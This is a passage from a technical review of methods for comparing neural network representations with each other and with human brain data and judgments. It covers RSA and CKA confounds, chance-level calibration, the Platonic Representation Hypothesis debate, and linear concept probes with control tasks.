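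Their simplest demonstration compares the same two systems on two datasets of points on a plane. One system's similarities depend on the distance between two points, and the other's depend on the angle between them as seen from the origin. In the first dataset, the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units apart and differ in direction by 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters and their similarity tables correlate highly. In the second dataset, the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the system that uses angles cannot separate the clusters and the correlation is low.

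Dujmović and colleagues then produced the same effects with images. They trained an image network to sort photographs into ten classes and computed the distances between classes in its last convolutional layer. They then added one pixel to each photograph, in a position that indicated its class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the first network's distances between classes. If that network placed cats near dogs, the cat pixel would tend to be near the dog pixel.

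A second network, trained on the marked photographs, learned to rely on the pixel. It classified marked photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on unmarked ones, while the first network performed equally well on both. Yet on marked photographs, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. On unmarked photographs, the score was low. The score was also much lower for networks trained with pixel positions unrelated to the first network's distances, or with positions that reversed them. Those networks also classified marked photographs perfectly, so separating the same ten classes was not enough to produce the high score.

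The next experiment replaced the first network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. Some networks relied entirely on a small white patch, placed so that the distances between categories mirrored those in the recordings. These networks matched the recordings as well as networks trained on the ordinary images did. The monkeys had seen the images without patches, so they and the networks did not receive quite the same stimuli. The result still shows that a network can match a brain region well while relying only on a feature that was not available to the animal.

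In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without consulting any brain data, because nobody would copy a brain's distances into a set of photographs by accident. The 92 test images showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers put the pixels for animate things near one another, and put the pixels for two faces closer together than the pixels for a face and a body. Networks trained on five such arrangements matched recordings from human cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. Networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched the recordings significantly worse.

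Any feature that follows the same hierarchy of categories could have this effect, and colour, texture and background may well follow it in ordinary photographs. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaking a high score for a shared mechanism is "not just possible but also probable." Their experiments are better evidence that the mistake is possible than that it is probable. They acknowledge that they have not shown whether such confounds explain any published result, and a hand-designed pixel layout is weak evidence of how closely real textures follow the hierarchy.

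There is better evidence that results depend on which ordinary research stimuli are used. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) compared 14 vision networks with human brain activity to test whether any matched a person's brain as well as other people's brains did. For photographs of real objects, several networks met that standard in the early visual areas, but none did in the higher ones. For artificial objects, none met it in the early areas and only one did in the higher areas. A researcher who tested only real objects would have judged the networks' match to the early areas much more favourably, though the experiment with artificial objects had only six participants.

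### What a high score still establishes

Dujmović and colleagues object to the inferences people draw from RSA, not to the method itself. Its proponents can reply that RSA was never meant to identify features. Schütt and colleagues describe the distance matrix as a summary of the information any linear readout could extract, provided the noise is equal in all directions. By that standard the pixel network's high score is correct, because the same classes can be read out of both networks and the distances between classes are similar.

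On a stronger defence, representations get their meaning from their relations to one another, so two systems with the same pattern of distances represent the stimuli alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even someone who accepts this has to deal with the modulation effect, because the pattern depends on the stimuli. Their reply seems right for anyone who wants to rely on a concept in new situations. The two networks arrange marked photographs alike, but a developer who took this as evidence of a shared concept of *cat* would find that the similarity does not extend to unmarked photographs.

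Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on more varied datasets, running controlled experiments that vary the suspected features, and describing a high score as similar geometry instead of similar representation. Their recommendation to combine RSA with other measures, such as CKA, is less helpful here because the same confound can affect every measure computed on confounded photographs. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) extend the objection to regression in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, using the same macaque data to argue that a network can predict brain activity well without being a good model of it.

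### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs of white dogs on grass have similar pixels, and a network's early layers tend to preserve such similarities even if its weights are random. Two networks can therefore have similar distance matrices because both received the same photographs.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues show this with the first layer of an image network. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to the weights of a trained one. On 20 small photographs, the CKA between the two random networks was 0.99. The CKA between the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar photographs was only 0.95, though that pair should have been more similar.

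Their correction subtracts the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs can explain. With K for a network's similarity matrix and K⁰ for the matrix computed from the raw inputs, the corrected matrix is

K − αK⁰, where α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

This α is the regression coefficient that makes the remainder as small as possible. The researcher corrects both networks' matrices and then compares the remainders. For CKA, the researcher also removes negative eigenvalues so that the remainder is again a valid table of inner products. After correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

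The benefit of correcting CKA depends on the depth of the layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether CKA could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from random pairs in each of eight successive blocks of layers. In the fourth block, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks, while corrected CKA identified all of them. From the fifth block onwards, neither version identified more than 4%.

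Using this correction to compare a model with people is riskier. Suppose that in the photographs for the four-item example, both animals stand on grass and both vehicles on tarmac, so that the input distance is 1 within a category and 3 across categories. Applying the formula to the distances gives an α of 2.11 for model A and 2.82 for people, and leaves these remainders:

| Pair | Input distance | Remainder, model A | Remainder, people |
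|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 1 | −0.11 | −0.82 |
| car, truck | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| dog, car | 3 | −0.34 | 0.55 |
| wolf, truck | 3 | −0.26 | −1.45 |
| wolf, car | 3 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| dog, truck | 3 | 0.37 | 1.55 |

The rank correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.31. That would be a fair result if the model had been tracking the ground, but the result would be the same if it had been tracking animals, because kind and ground vary together in these photographs and the regression removes both. The regression also can't remove confounds the researcher hasn't measured, and Dujmović and colleagues point out that with natural photographs the confounds are usually unknown. Regression is useful for discounting raw pixel similarity in early layers, but separating a concept from something that always accompanies it requires different photographs.

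### Networks that do the same job with different matrices

The confounds so far raise the similarity scores of systems that differ. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which two networks do the same job equally well but have different similarity matrices. This can happen when the stimuli have a symmetry, meaning that some transformation, such as a rotation, leaves the whole set of possible stimuli unchanged.

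Their basic example is a network that represents compass directions with four units. Each unit has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly for any φ, so no value of φ is better than another.

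The similarities depend on φ. If φ is 0, the units prefer east, north, west and south. East activates only one unit and north activates only another, so their inner product is 0. If φ is 45 degrees, east activates the north-east and south-east units at 0.71 each, and north activates the north-east and north-west units at 0.71 each. Both activate the north-east unit, so their inner product is 0.5. In general, the inner product of neighbouring directions is sin φ cos φ, and that of opposite directions is always 0.

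Suppose people judge east to be more like north than like west. In the network with φ = 45 degrees, east is also closer to north than to west, and the network's RSA score against people is perfect. In the network with φ = 0, all four directions are equally far apart, so its score is undefined, or 0 if ties are broken at random. Linear CKA between the two networks is 0.82. They differ only in where the first unit happens to point, but a researcher could easily conclude that one has the human concept of direction and the other does not.

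Adding units reduces the problem. For n units of this kind, where n is a multiple of 4, the inner product in the normalised matrix varies with φ by (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that training can reverse this improvement. In some networks with 15 units, the units came to share four preferred directions, and in others a penalty on activity left only four units active.

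They found the same effect with images. They trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct a handwritten Japanese character shown at 180 angles. A network's φ was unrelated to how well it reconstructed the character (correlation 0.03), but CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference between their φ values grew (correlation −0.91).

This matters most for concepts with a symmetry, such as direction or orientation. Rotating the set of all animals has no obvious meaning, so the result gives little reason to dismiss a low score on objects. When a concept has a symmetry, a researcher should check whether a linear map from the activations recovers the human arrangement before concluding that the model lacks it.

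### Who did what to whom

For sentences, the counterpart of pixel similarity is shared words. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" use the same words but describe opposite events. Most sentence pairs in a random sample share few words and differ in meaning, so a model that ignored word order could still do well.

In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) built a set of 108 sentences to separate similarity in wording from similarity in meaning. The sentences form six groups of 18, each group made by altering a base sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director." Some alterations add details of time or place, which changes the words but little of the meaning. Others swap the roles, so that the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. Of the 5,778 possible sentence pairs, 918 are from the same group. Thirty people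 read the sentences during fMRI, and 502 others rated how similar paired sentences were in meaning.

Fodor and colleagues compared several kinds of model. One averages a fixed vector for each word and so ignores word order. They also tested five transformers, whose scores they averaged. Another model represents each sentence as a graph of its meaning, and a hybrid sorts the words into roles, such as agent and location, and compares two sentences role by role. Over all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with activity in the brain's language areas, and the transformers' average was only 0.001 from that of the model that ignores word order. On the 918 pairs within groups, the models separated:

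| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role-by-role hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Sentences with swapped roles were more similar in the transformers' representations than in people's judgments or brain activity. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a sentence representation the way the brain does.

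The brain correlations are a weak basis for that conclusion. The best model reached only 0.070, and people's ratings correlated with brain activity at close to zero, lower than the hybrid did. Fodor and colleagues suggest that comparing many similar pairs may have changed how people rated them, but the result leaves it unclear which human data a model should match. A reviewer whose comments appear with *When word order matters* adds that the models built on sentence structure correlated most clearly with visual areas, and that their correlations with other areas fell once the analysis controlled for visual activity. Fodor and colleagues report that the models still ranked in the same order after this control.

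The ratings are more reliable and show a smaller gap between the transformers and the hybrid. GPT-4 also reached 0.838 on the same pairs when the researchers asked it how similar the sentences were. Transformers can evidently work out who did what to whom, but this information has little influence on the overall similarity of their sentence vectors.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, reach a similar conclusion without brain data. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author," with its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer," and with its reversal, "the author saved the lawyer." People rated the passive as more similar to the original, but in all four language models tested, the reversal was more similar.

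That design still has a confound, because the passive adds the words "was" and "by" while the reversal adds nothing. Denning and colleagues therefore wrote 1,200 more sentences that combined 12 grammatical structures with both assignments of roles, so that sentences with the same meaning no longer always shared fewer words than sentences with reversed roles. Overall similarity still did not reflect the roles. They also searched for any part of the layers' activations that did, with limited success. Some parts of the models' attention mechanism did capture the roles regardless of grammatical structure. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and no training on human preferences, so the result may not hold for current systems.

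The meanings of harm and consent depend partly on who acts on whom. A model could match human judgments of single nouns perfectly and still represent "the guard hurt the prisoner" and "the prisoner hurt the guard" with nearly the same vector.

### Building a better stimulus set

A researcher can first decide which distinctions matter, then include enough items to test each one. To test whether a model distinguishes dogs from wolves as people do, the stimulus set needs many canines. It also needs some unrelated items to test whether the model makes broad distinctions.

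The next step is to list the nuisance features, which vary along with the target concept but aren't part of it, and to cross them with the concept. For kind and ground, this means photographing both dogs and cars on both grass and tarmac. Ten photographs of each combination give 780 pairs. Across these pairs, a matrix that records only whether two photographs differ in kind correlates at −0.03 with one that records only whether they differ in ground. If every dog stood on grass and every car on tarmac, the two matrices would be identical.

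Researchers can cross abstract concepts with other features in the same way. The earlier consent example had two surgery patients, one willing and one never asked, but its only tenant was willing. Adding a tenant whose landlord raises the rent without asking completes the design, because consent then varies within each setting. However, each added two-valued feature doubles the number of combinations, so crossing a two-valued concept with five such features requires 64 combinations.

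Crossing features works only for those that someone has thought of. Comparing candidate models can reveal others. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposes testing vision models on images that they classify differently. An optimisation procedure can generate these images by increasing the disagreement between two models. A person's answer can't agree with both models, so it counts against at least one of them. The method also doesn't require knowing the correct label in advance, which is necessary when searching for images that fool a single model.

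Avitan and Golan apply the same idea when they suggest using triplets on which the models disagree. Given a dog on tarmac, a wolf on grass and a car on tarmac, a model that groups images by whether they show an animal picks the car as the odd one out, while one that groups them by the ground picks the wolf. If most people pick the dog, both models are wrong. Because the researcher chose these triplets for the disagreement between models, the score on them does not estimate how well either model matches people in general and should be reported separately from the score on a random sample.

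Researchers need to repeat the comparison on a second set of stimuli from a different source, with the layer, distance measure and correlation measure fixed beforehand. Splitting one collection of photographs in half is not enough, since both halves will have similar lighting and backgrounds. If a model scores 0.6 on one set and 0.3 on the other, the average of 0.45 doesn't describe its result on either set, but comparing the sets may help identify the feature responsible for the gap.

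Finally, researchers should report separate scores for pairs within categories, pairs across categories, and pairs where the concept and its nuisance features conflict, as well as a score for the whole set. Each subset needs its own noise ceiling because reliability can differ between subsets. In the ratings that Fodor and colleagues collected, reliability was 0.95 for pairs within a group and 0.72 for the rest, even though pairs within a group require finer distinctions. People rated nearly all the unrelated pairs close to the bottom of the scale, which left little real variation for any model to predict.

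## Separating real similarity from chance

If a researcher fills two layers of 4,096 units with unrelated random numbers for 1,024 stimuli, the linear CKA between the layers is about 0.80. The score depends on the number of units and stimuli, so choosing different stimuli doesn't prevent this. Searching many layers for the best match raises the score further. A score therefore means little until the researcher knows what unrelated representations would score.

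### Why unrelated representations score above zero

Suppose X and Y both have n rows and d columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After the columns are centred, the numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², is the sum of the squared dot products between each column of X and each column of Y. The dot product of two unrelated columns is positive or negative by chance, but its square is never negative and averages n − 1. There are d² pairs of columns, so the numerator averages d²(n − 1).

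The bottom of the formula compares each matrix with itself. The d(d − 1) pairs of different columns again contribute n − 1 each on average. Each column paired with itself contributes much more, (n − 1)(n + 1) on average. These add up to d(n − 1)(n + d), so

CKA ≈ d²(n − 1) / [d(n − 1)(n + d)] = d / (n + d)

With d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, this is 0.80. With d = 768 and n = 10,000, it is 0.07.

If the widths differ, the score is about √[d₁/(n + d₁) × d₂/(n + d₂)]. Comparisons with people often involve few stimuli, which raises this chance score. A 30-dimensional human embedding of 128 objects would score about 0.43 against an unrelated layer of 4,096 units. A 66-dimensional embedding of all 1,854 THINGS objects would score about 0.15 against the same layer.

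These formulas assume that a layer varies equally in all directions, and real layers do not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the stimuli:

√(γ₁γ₂) / (n − 1), where γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variation along a layer's i-th principal component, and γ is the effective number of dimensions. γ is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and 50 when it is spread equally over 50 directions. Two layers that each have γ = 50 have a chance level of 0.05 over 1,024 stimuli, however many units they have.

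Width also inflates CKA scores when two representations really are similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this for two Gaussian representations that share part of their signal. If their true CKA is c, the calculation above gives a measured score of about (cn + d)/(n + d). With 4,096 units and 1,024 stimuli, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for pure noise. RSA did not have this problem in the paper's simulations, where its score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width.

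### What the debiased estimators correct

CKA's inflation comes from the diagonal of the similarity matrix, which RSA leaves out. A stimulus's inner product with itself is always positive. For random features, each diagonal entry of XXᵀ and YYᵀ is about d, while the other entries scatter around zero. When CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the products, the positive diagonal products accumulate while the others tend to cancel.

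The modified RV coefficient removes the diagonals before comparing the matrices, but works only for linear CKA. Debiased CKA works with any kernel and uses an estimator by Song and colleagues that also corrects for the effects of centring. Debiased CKA can be slightly negative. Shi and colleagues show that it averages exactly zero over all shuffles, with a typical deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 for 1,024 stimuli.

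Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that uncorrected CKA can be high even when there is no real match. They compared two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at THINGS photographs, then repeated the comparison after shuffling which recording went with which photograph. With MEG, which measures magnetic fields from brain activity, uncorrected CKA was as high for the shuffled data as for the real data, and both scores rose from earlier to later network layers. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled data. For the real data, it was slightly positive with fMRI and showed no match with MEG.

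Debiased CKA has the opposite fault when researchers record only some of a system's units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, find that it then shrinks the true value by a factor of about

1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)]

where q is the number of recorded units and γ describes the full population. If two identical populations have 300 effective dimensions and the researcher records 200 units from each, the score is 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues' own estimator corrects for sampling both stimuli and units. The correction matters most for brain data, since an electrode array reaches a small fraction of the neurons in a region, whereas a researcher can usually record every unit in a model's layer.

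### The best of many layers

Many researchers compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 768 would be about three standard deviations above the average by chance, compared with one for the best of four. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score by luck.

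The search also favours layers with a high chance level. If unrelated data would score 0.1 in one layer and 0.4 in another, the maximum will usually come from the second. Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models from random numbers, with 2 to 128 layers each. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers, even though the models were unrelated. Correcting the score for each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem.

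### Null calibration step by step

Gröger and colleagues' solution is to repeat the whole analysis, including the search, on data in which any real relationship has been destroyed:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the stimuli for one system, so that its row for "dog" might line up with the other system's row for "truck". Use the same shuffle in every layer.
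3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
5. Sort the K shuffled scores together with T. The threshold τ is the score 95% of the way up the list, which for K = 200 is the 191st of 201.
6. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as T) / (K + 1).
7. Rescale the score to (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if T is below τ.

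A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. This is the true value in the Gaussian example above, although in practice the result will be slightly low because the threshold lies a little above the average shuffled score. If the stimuli are interchangeable, the procedure declares unrelated systems similar at most 5% of the time. Researchers have to refit any fitted alignment, such as Procrustes or a linear map, after every shuffle.

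Four items are few enough to try every pairing. Model A's RSA score against people was 0.83. Of the 24 ways to match its four points with the human labels, three score at least 0.83. These are the correct pairing, one that swaps dog with wolf and car with truck (also 0.83), and one that swaps dog with truck and wolf with car (0.89). The p-value is therefore 3/24, or 0.125, so the correlation is not significant.

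### What the shuffle leaves in

Calibrating a similarity score against shuffled data protects against chance but not against confounds, because shuffling destroys every relationship between the two systems, including the ones a researcher would want to exclude. In experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, a network that relied on a single added pixel matched one that recognised objects. Shuffling the photographs would scramble the pixels along with the objects, so the shuffled scores would be low and the real score would stand out.

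A model can also pass the shuffle test by capturing only a broad distinction. With 128 objects in eight categories, a model that separates only the categories would easily beat the shuffled scores. A stricter test shuffles objects only within their categories. The shuffled scores then still include the category match, so a model can exceed them only by matching finer distinctions within the categories. In the four-item example, the wheels detector would fail this test because swapping dog with wolf doesn't change its score.

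Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for a related reason. Ten photographs of each of 100 objects are not 1,000 independent stimuli, and treating them as independent makes the p-value too small. The shuffle therefore has to preserve the grouping of photographs by object.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known dispute over chance similarity is about how similar models are to one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that capable neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models can get closer to the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

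Huh and colleagues measured similarity by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each stimulus i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each system, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and computes

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two systems have in common. If the systems are unrelated and there are n items, each of an item's k neighbours in A has a k/(n − 1) probability of also being among its k neighbours in B, so the expected overlap by chance is the same fraction. Unlike CKA's chance level, this doesn't depend on the number of units. In the four-item example with k = 1, model A and people have the same nearest neighbour for every item, so their overlap is 1, compared with 1/3 by chance. The wheels detector also has an overlap of 1 with people.

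Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. It gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, which is far above the chance level of 0.01 but still means that fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference. They also concede that images and text carry different information, and that their mathematical argument strictly holds only when each is a complete record of the same events.

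Gröger and colleagues repeated this test on 204 pairs of vision and language models and calibrated the scores. For each measure, they computed how strongly similarity correlated with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes alignment (fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

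The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. Even local distances appear to differ. A version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) that counts only very close neighbours gave raw scores near 1, but they fell to about 0 after calibration.

After calibration, all 204 pairs remained significantly similar on both kinds of measure, so the dispute is about whether similarity grows with capability. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since matching the whole geometry would imply matching neighbours. They acknowledge that there is no true scale of similarity to check against, and that they cannot explain why only neighbourhoods would converge.

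### Which items are related, and how far apart

CKA compares the whole arrangement of representations and depends on the distances between them, while nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores how far away the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues attributed a difference between the two measures to local versus global scale, when it is mainly due to whether the measure uses distances.

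To separate real similarity from chance, You and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees, which gave them a global measure that ignores exact distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The links are dog–wolf, car–truck and dog–car for model A, and dog–wolf, car–truck and wolf–truck for people. The trees share two of three links, an overlap of 0.67. Unrelated trees share 2/n of their links on average, which is 0.5 for four items but only 0.002 for 1,024.

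After calibration, spanning-tree overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. It correlated at 0.97 with neighbour overlap. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models' distances for it diverge:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

Here D is the link's length relative to the long distances in that model, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. The table shows how much of the original overlap remained and the weight of a link whose length differs by 10%.

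| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Spanning-tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues point out that the scores had to fall as the requirement became stricter. The increase with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. They concede that a spanning tree captures only one form of global structure.

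That concession matters because a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. In the four-item example, both shared links are of this kind, and the trees differ only in the link that joins animals to vehicles. Shared links that don't connect an item to its nearest neighbour were more common than expected by chance in nearly all the model pairs, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that these links increase with model size. Spanning trees therefore give weaker evidence of global convergence than the correlation of 0.97 suggests, because the two measures largely count the same links.

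Shi and colleagues also challenge the finding that calibration removes the CKA trend. When calibration includes a search over layers, the layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and it may not be the layer with the best match. If that chance level rises with model size, calibration can remove a real trend. Among the LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation between similarity and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, although neither figure is reliable with only three sizes. Among the Pythia models, where raw similarity grew faster than the threshold, the trend barely changed. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four model families.

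That preparation includes clipping extreme activations. Without clipping, the trends for one model family at a middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the result that everyone had reproduced depends on an easily overlooked step. The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed its trend, while Shi and colleagues, who measured trends within model families, found that calibration changed it by at most 0.06. The smaller change is to be expected, since the chance level of debiased CKA is already zero. It is still unresolved whether overall geometry converges.

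The word "local" is also misleading. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) are the nearest 1%, and the collection is so sparse that the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. With k still at 10, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When k stayed at 1% of the collection, the overlap was stable.

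Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer comparison that a larger collection requires. However, Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Koepke and colleagues also report that newer language models that score higher on reasoning tests no longer overlap more with vision models.

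*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes Gröger and colleagues' result as a sign that some of the reported convergence may be spurious correlation. If Shi and colleagues' objection fails, that is a fair reading of the part of the trend that calibration removed. The part that remained could also be spurious. For example, if black-and-white photographs on Wikipedia tend to have captions with early dates, old photographs will be neighbours for both models, and shuffling will not reveal the reason.

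### Convergence among models is not a match with people

None of the 204 pairs includes a person, and convergence among models is not evidence that they match people unless researchers measure people too. Even when two models are highly similar, one can match people much better than the other. For example, if the dissimilarities of two models have a Pearson correlation of 0.8, and those of the first model correlate at 0.5 with people's, the second model's correlation with people's could be anything from −0.12 to 0.92. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text and images, so they could share distinctions that people don't make.

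Huh and colleagues do offer some evidence about people. They cite earlier work on similarities between networks and brains. They also show that colours arranged by how often they occur together in photographs, and colours arranged by language models, both roughly resemble a standard colour space designed to match human perception. The colour comparison is direct evidence, but only for colour. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues treat brains only briefly. It predicts from their hypothesis that if brains share the representation models are approaching, whatever pushes models towards it should also bring them closer to brain activity.

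Researchers can run the same test with human choices. In Mahner and colleagues' study of vision models, the dimensions most widely shared among models predicted human choices better than the other dimensions did, but fell far short of the noise ceiling. To test for convergence on human concepts, a researcher would treat people as one more system, calibrate each model's similarity to them while accounting for the layer search, and check whether the calibrated score rises with capability. If models grew more alike while their similarity to people stayed flat, they would be converging on a set of concepts different from the human one.

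## Testing for a concept with probes

A similarity score summarises a whole set of stimuli, so it can be high even if the model handles one particular concept very differently from people. A concept probe tests for a single concept, such as *harmful*, in four steps:

1. People label examples as having the concept or not.
2. The researcher runs the model on each example and records the activations of one layer.
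3. The researcher fits a linear classifier to most of the examples.
4. The researcher runs the classifier on the remaining examples and compares its answers with the human labels.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who used them on image networks. Azaria and Mitchell later trained probes on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true.

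Even a very accurate probe can mislead. It may have learned the labels without relying on any relevant structure in the model, it may detect a feature that merely accompanies the concept, or it may correctly detect a concept that the model never uses.

### Choosing a direction, a layer and a probe

A linear probe gives each unit a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w · x + b

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, converts this score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and chooses w and b to make the human labels as probable as possible. The vector w is a concept direction. The probe's score depends only on how far an activation vector extends along w, so moving the activation vector at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

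A simpler concept direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. In the invented model A, the animals average (0, 1) and the vehicles (6, 1.5), so the direction from animal to vehicle is (6, 0.5). The dot products with this direction are 0 for dog, 1 for wolf, 36 for car and 37.5 for truck, so any threshold between 1 and 36 separates the groups. A concept with more than two values can need several directions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) extracts up to C − 1 directions from the weights of a probe for C classes.

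The difference of averages includes everything that differs on average between the groups, such as length or topic. Researchers can reduce this problem with contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ as little as possible except in the concept, such as "the patient agreed to the operation" and "the patient refused the operation". Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's, so the benefit comes from the choice of sentences. The medical topic is common to both groups and cancels out. Researchers still have to vary how the sentences express consent, because the vector also includes the difference between the words "agreed" and "refused".

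As with similarity scores, the final result should come from examples that were not used to fit the probe or choose its layer. Researchers usually choose the layer where the probe does best, but it may not be the layer that matters for behaviour. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe with access to the whole layer performed at ceiling at every depth of one model, although only a small part of the network responded to interventions.

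Probes also differ in capacity, meaning how complicated a rule they can learn. Suppose someone labels dog and truck "yes" and wolf and car "no". In model A, the line from dog to truck crosses the line from wolf to car, so no straight boundary can separate the two groups. A small neural network could learn this labelling easily. A probe with greater capacity can therefore find information that a linear probe misses, but it can also more easily learn labels that reflect nothing in the model's organisation.

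### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 options, using activations from the language model ELMo. They then created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and using that label in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

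Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Similarly, a probe with 95% accuracy on a concept and 80% on the control is less informative than one with 90% and 55%, because its selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies) is 15 points rather than 35.
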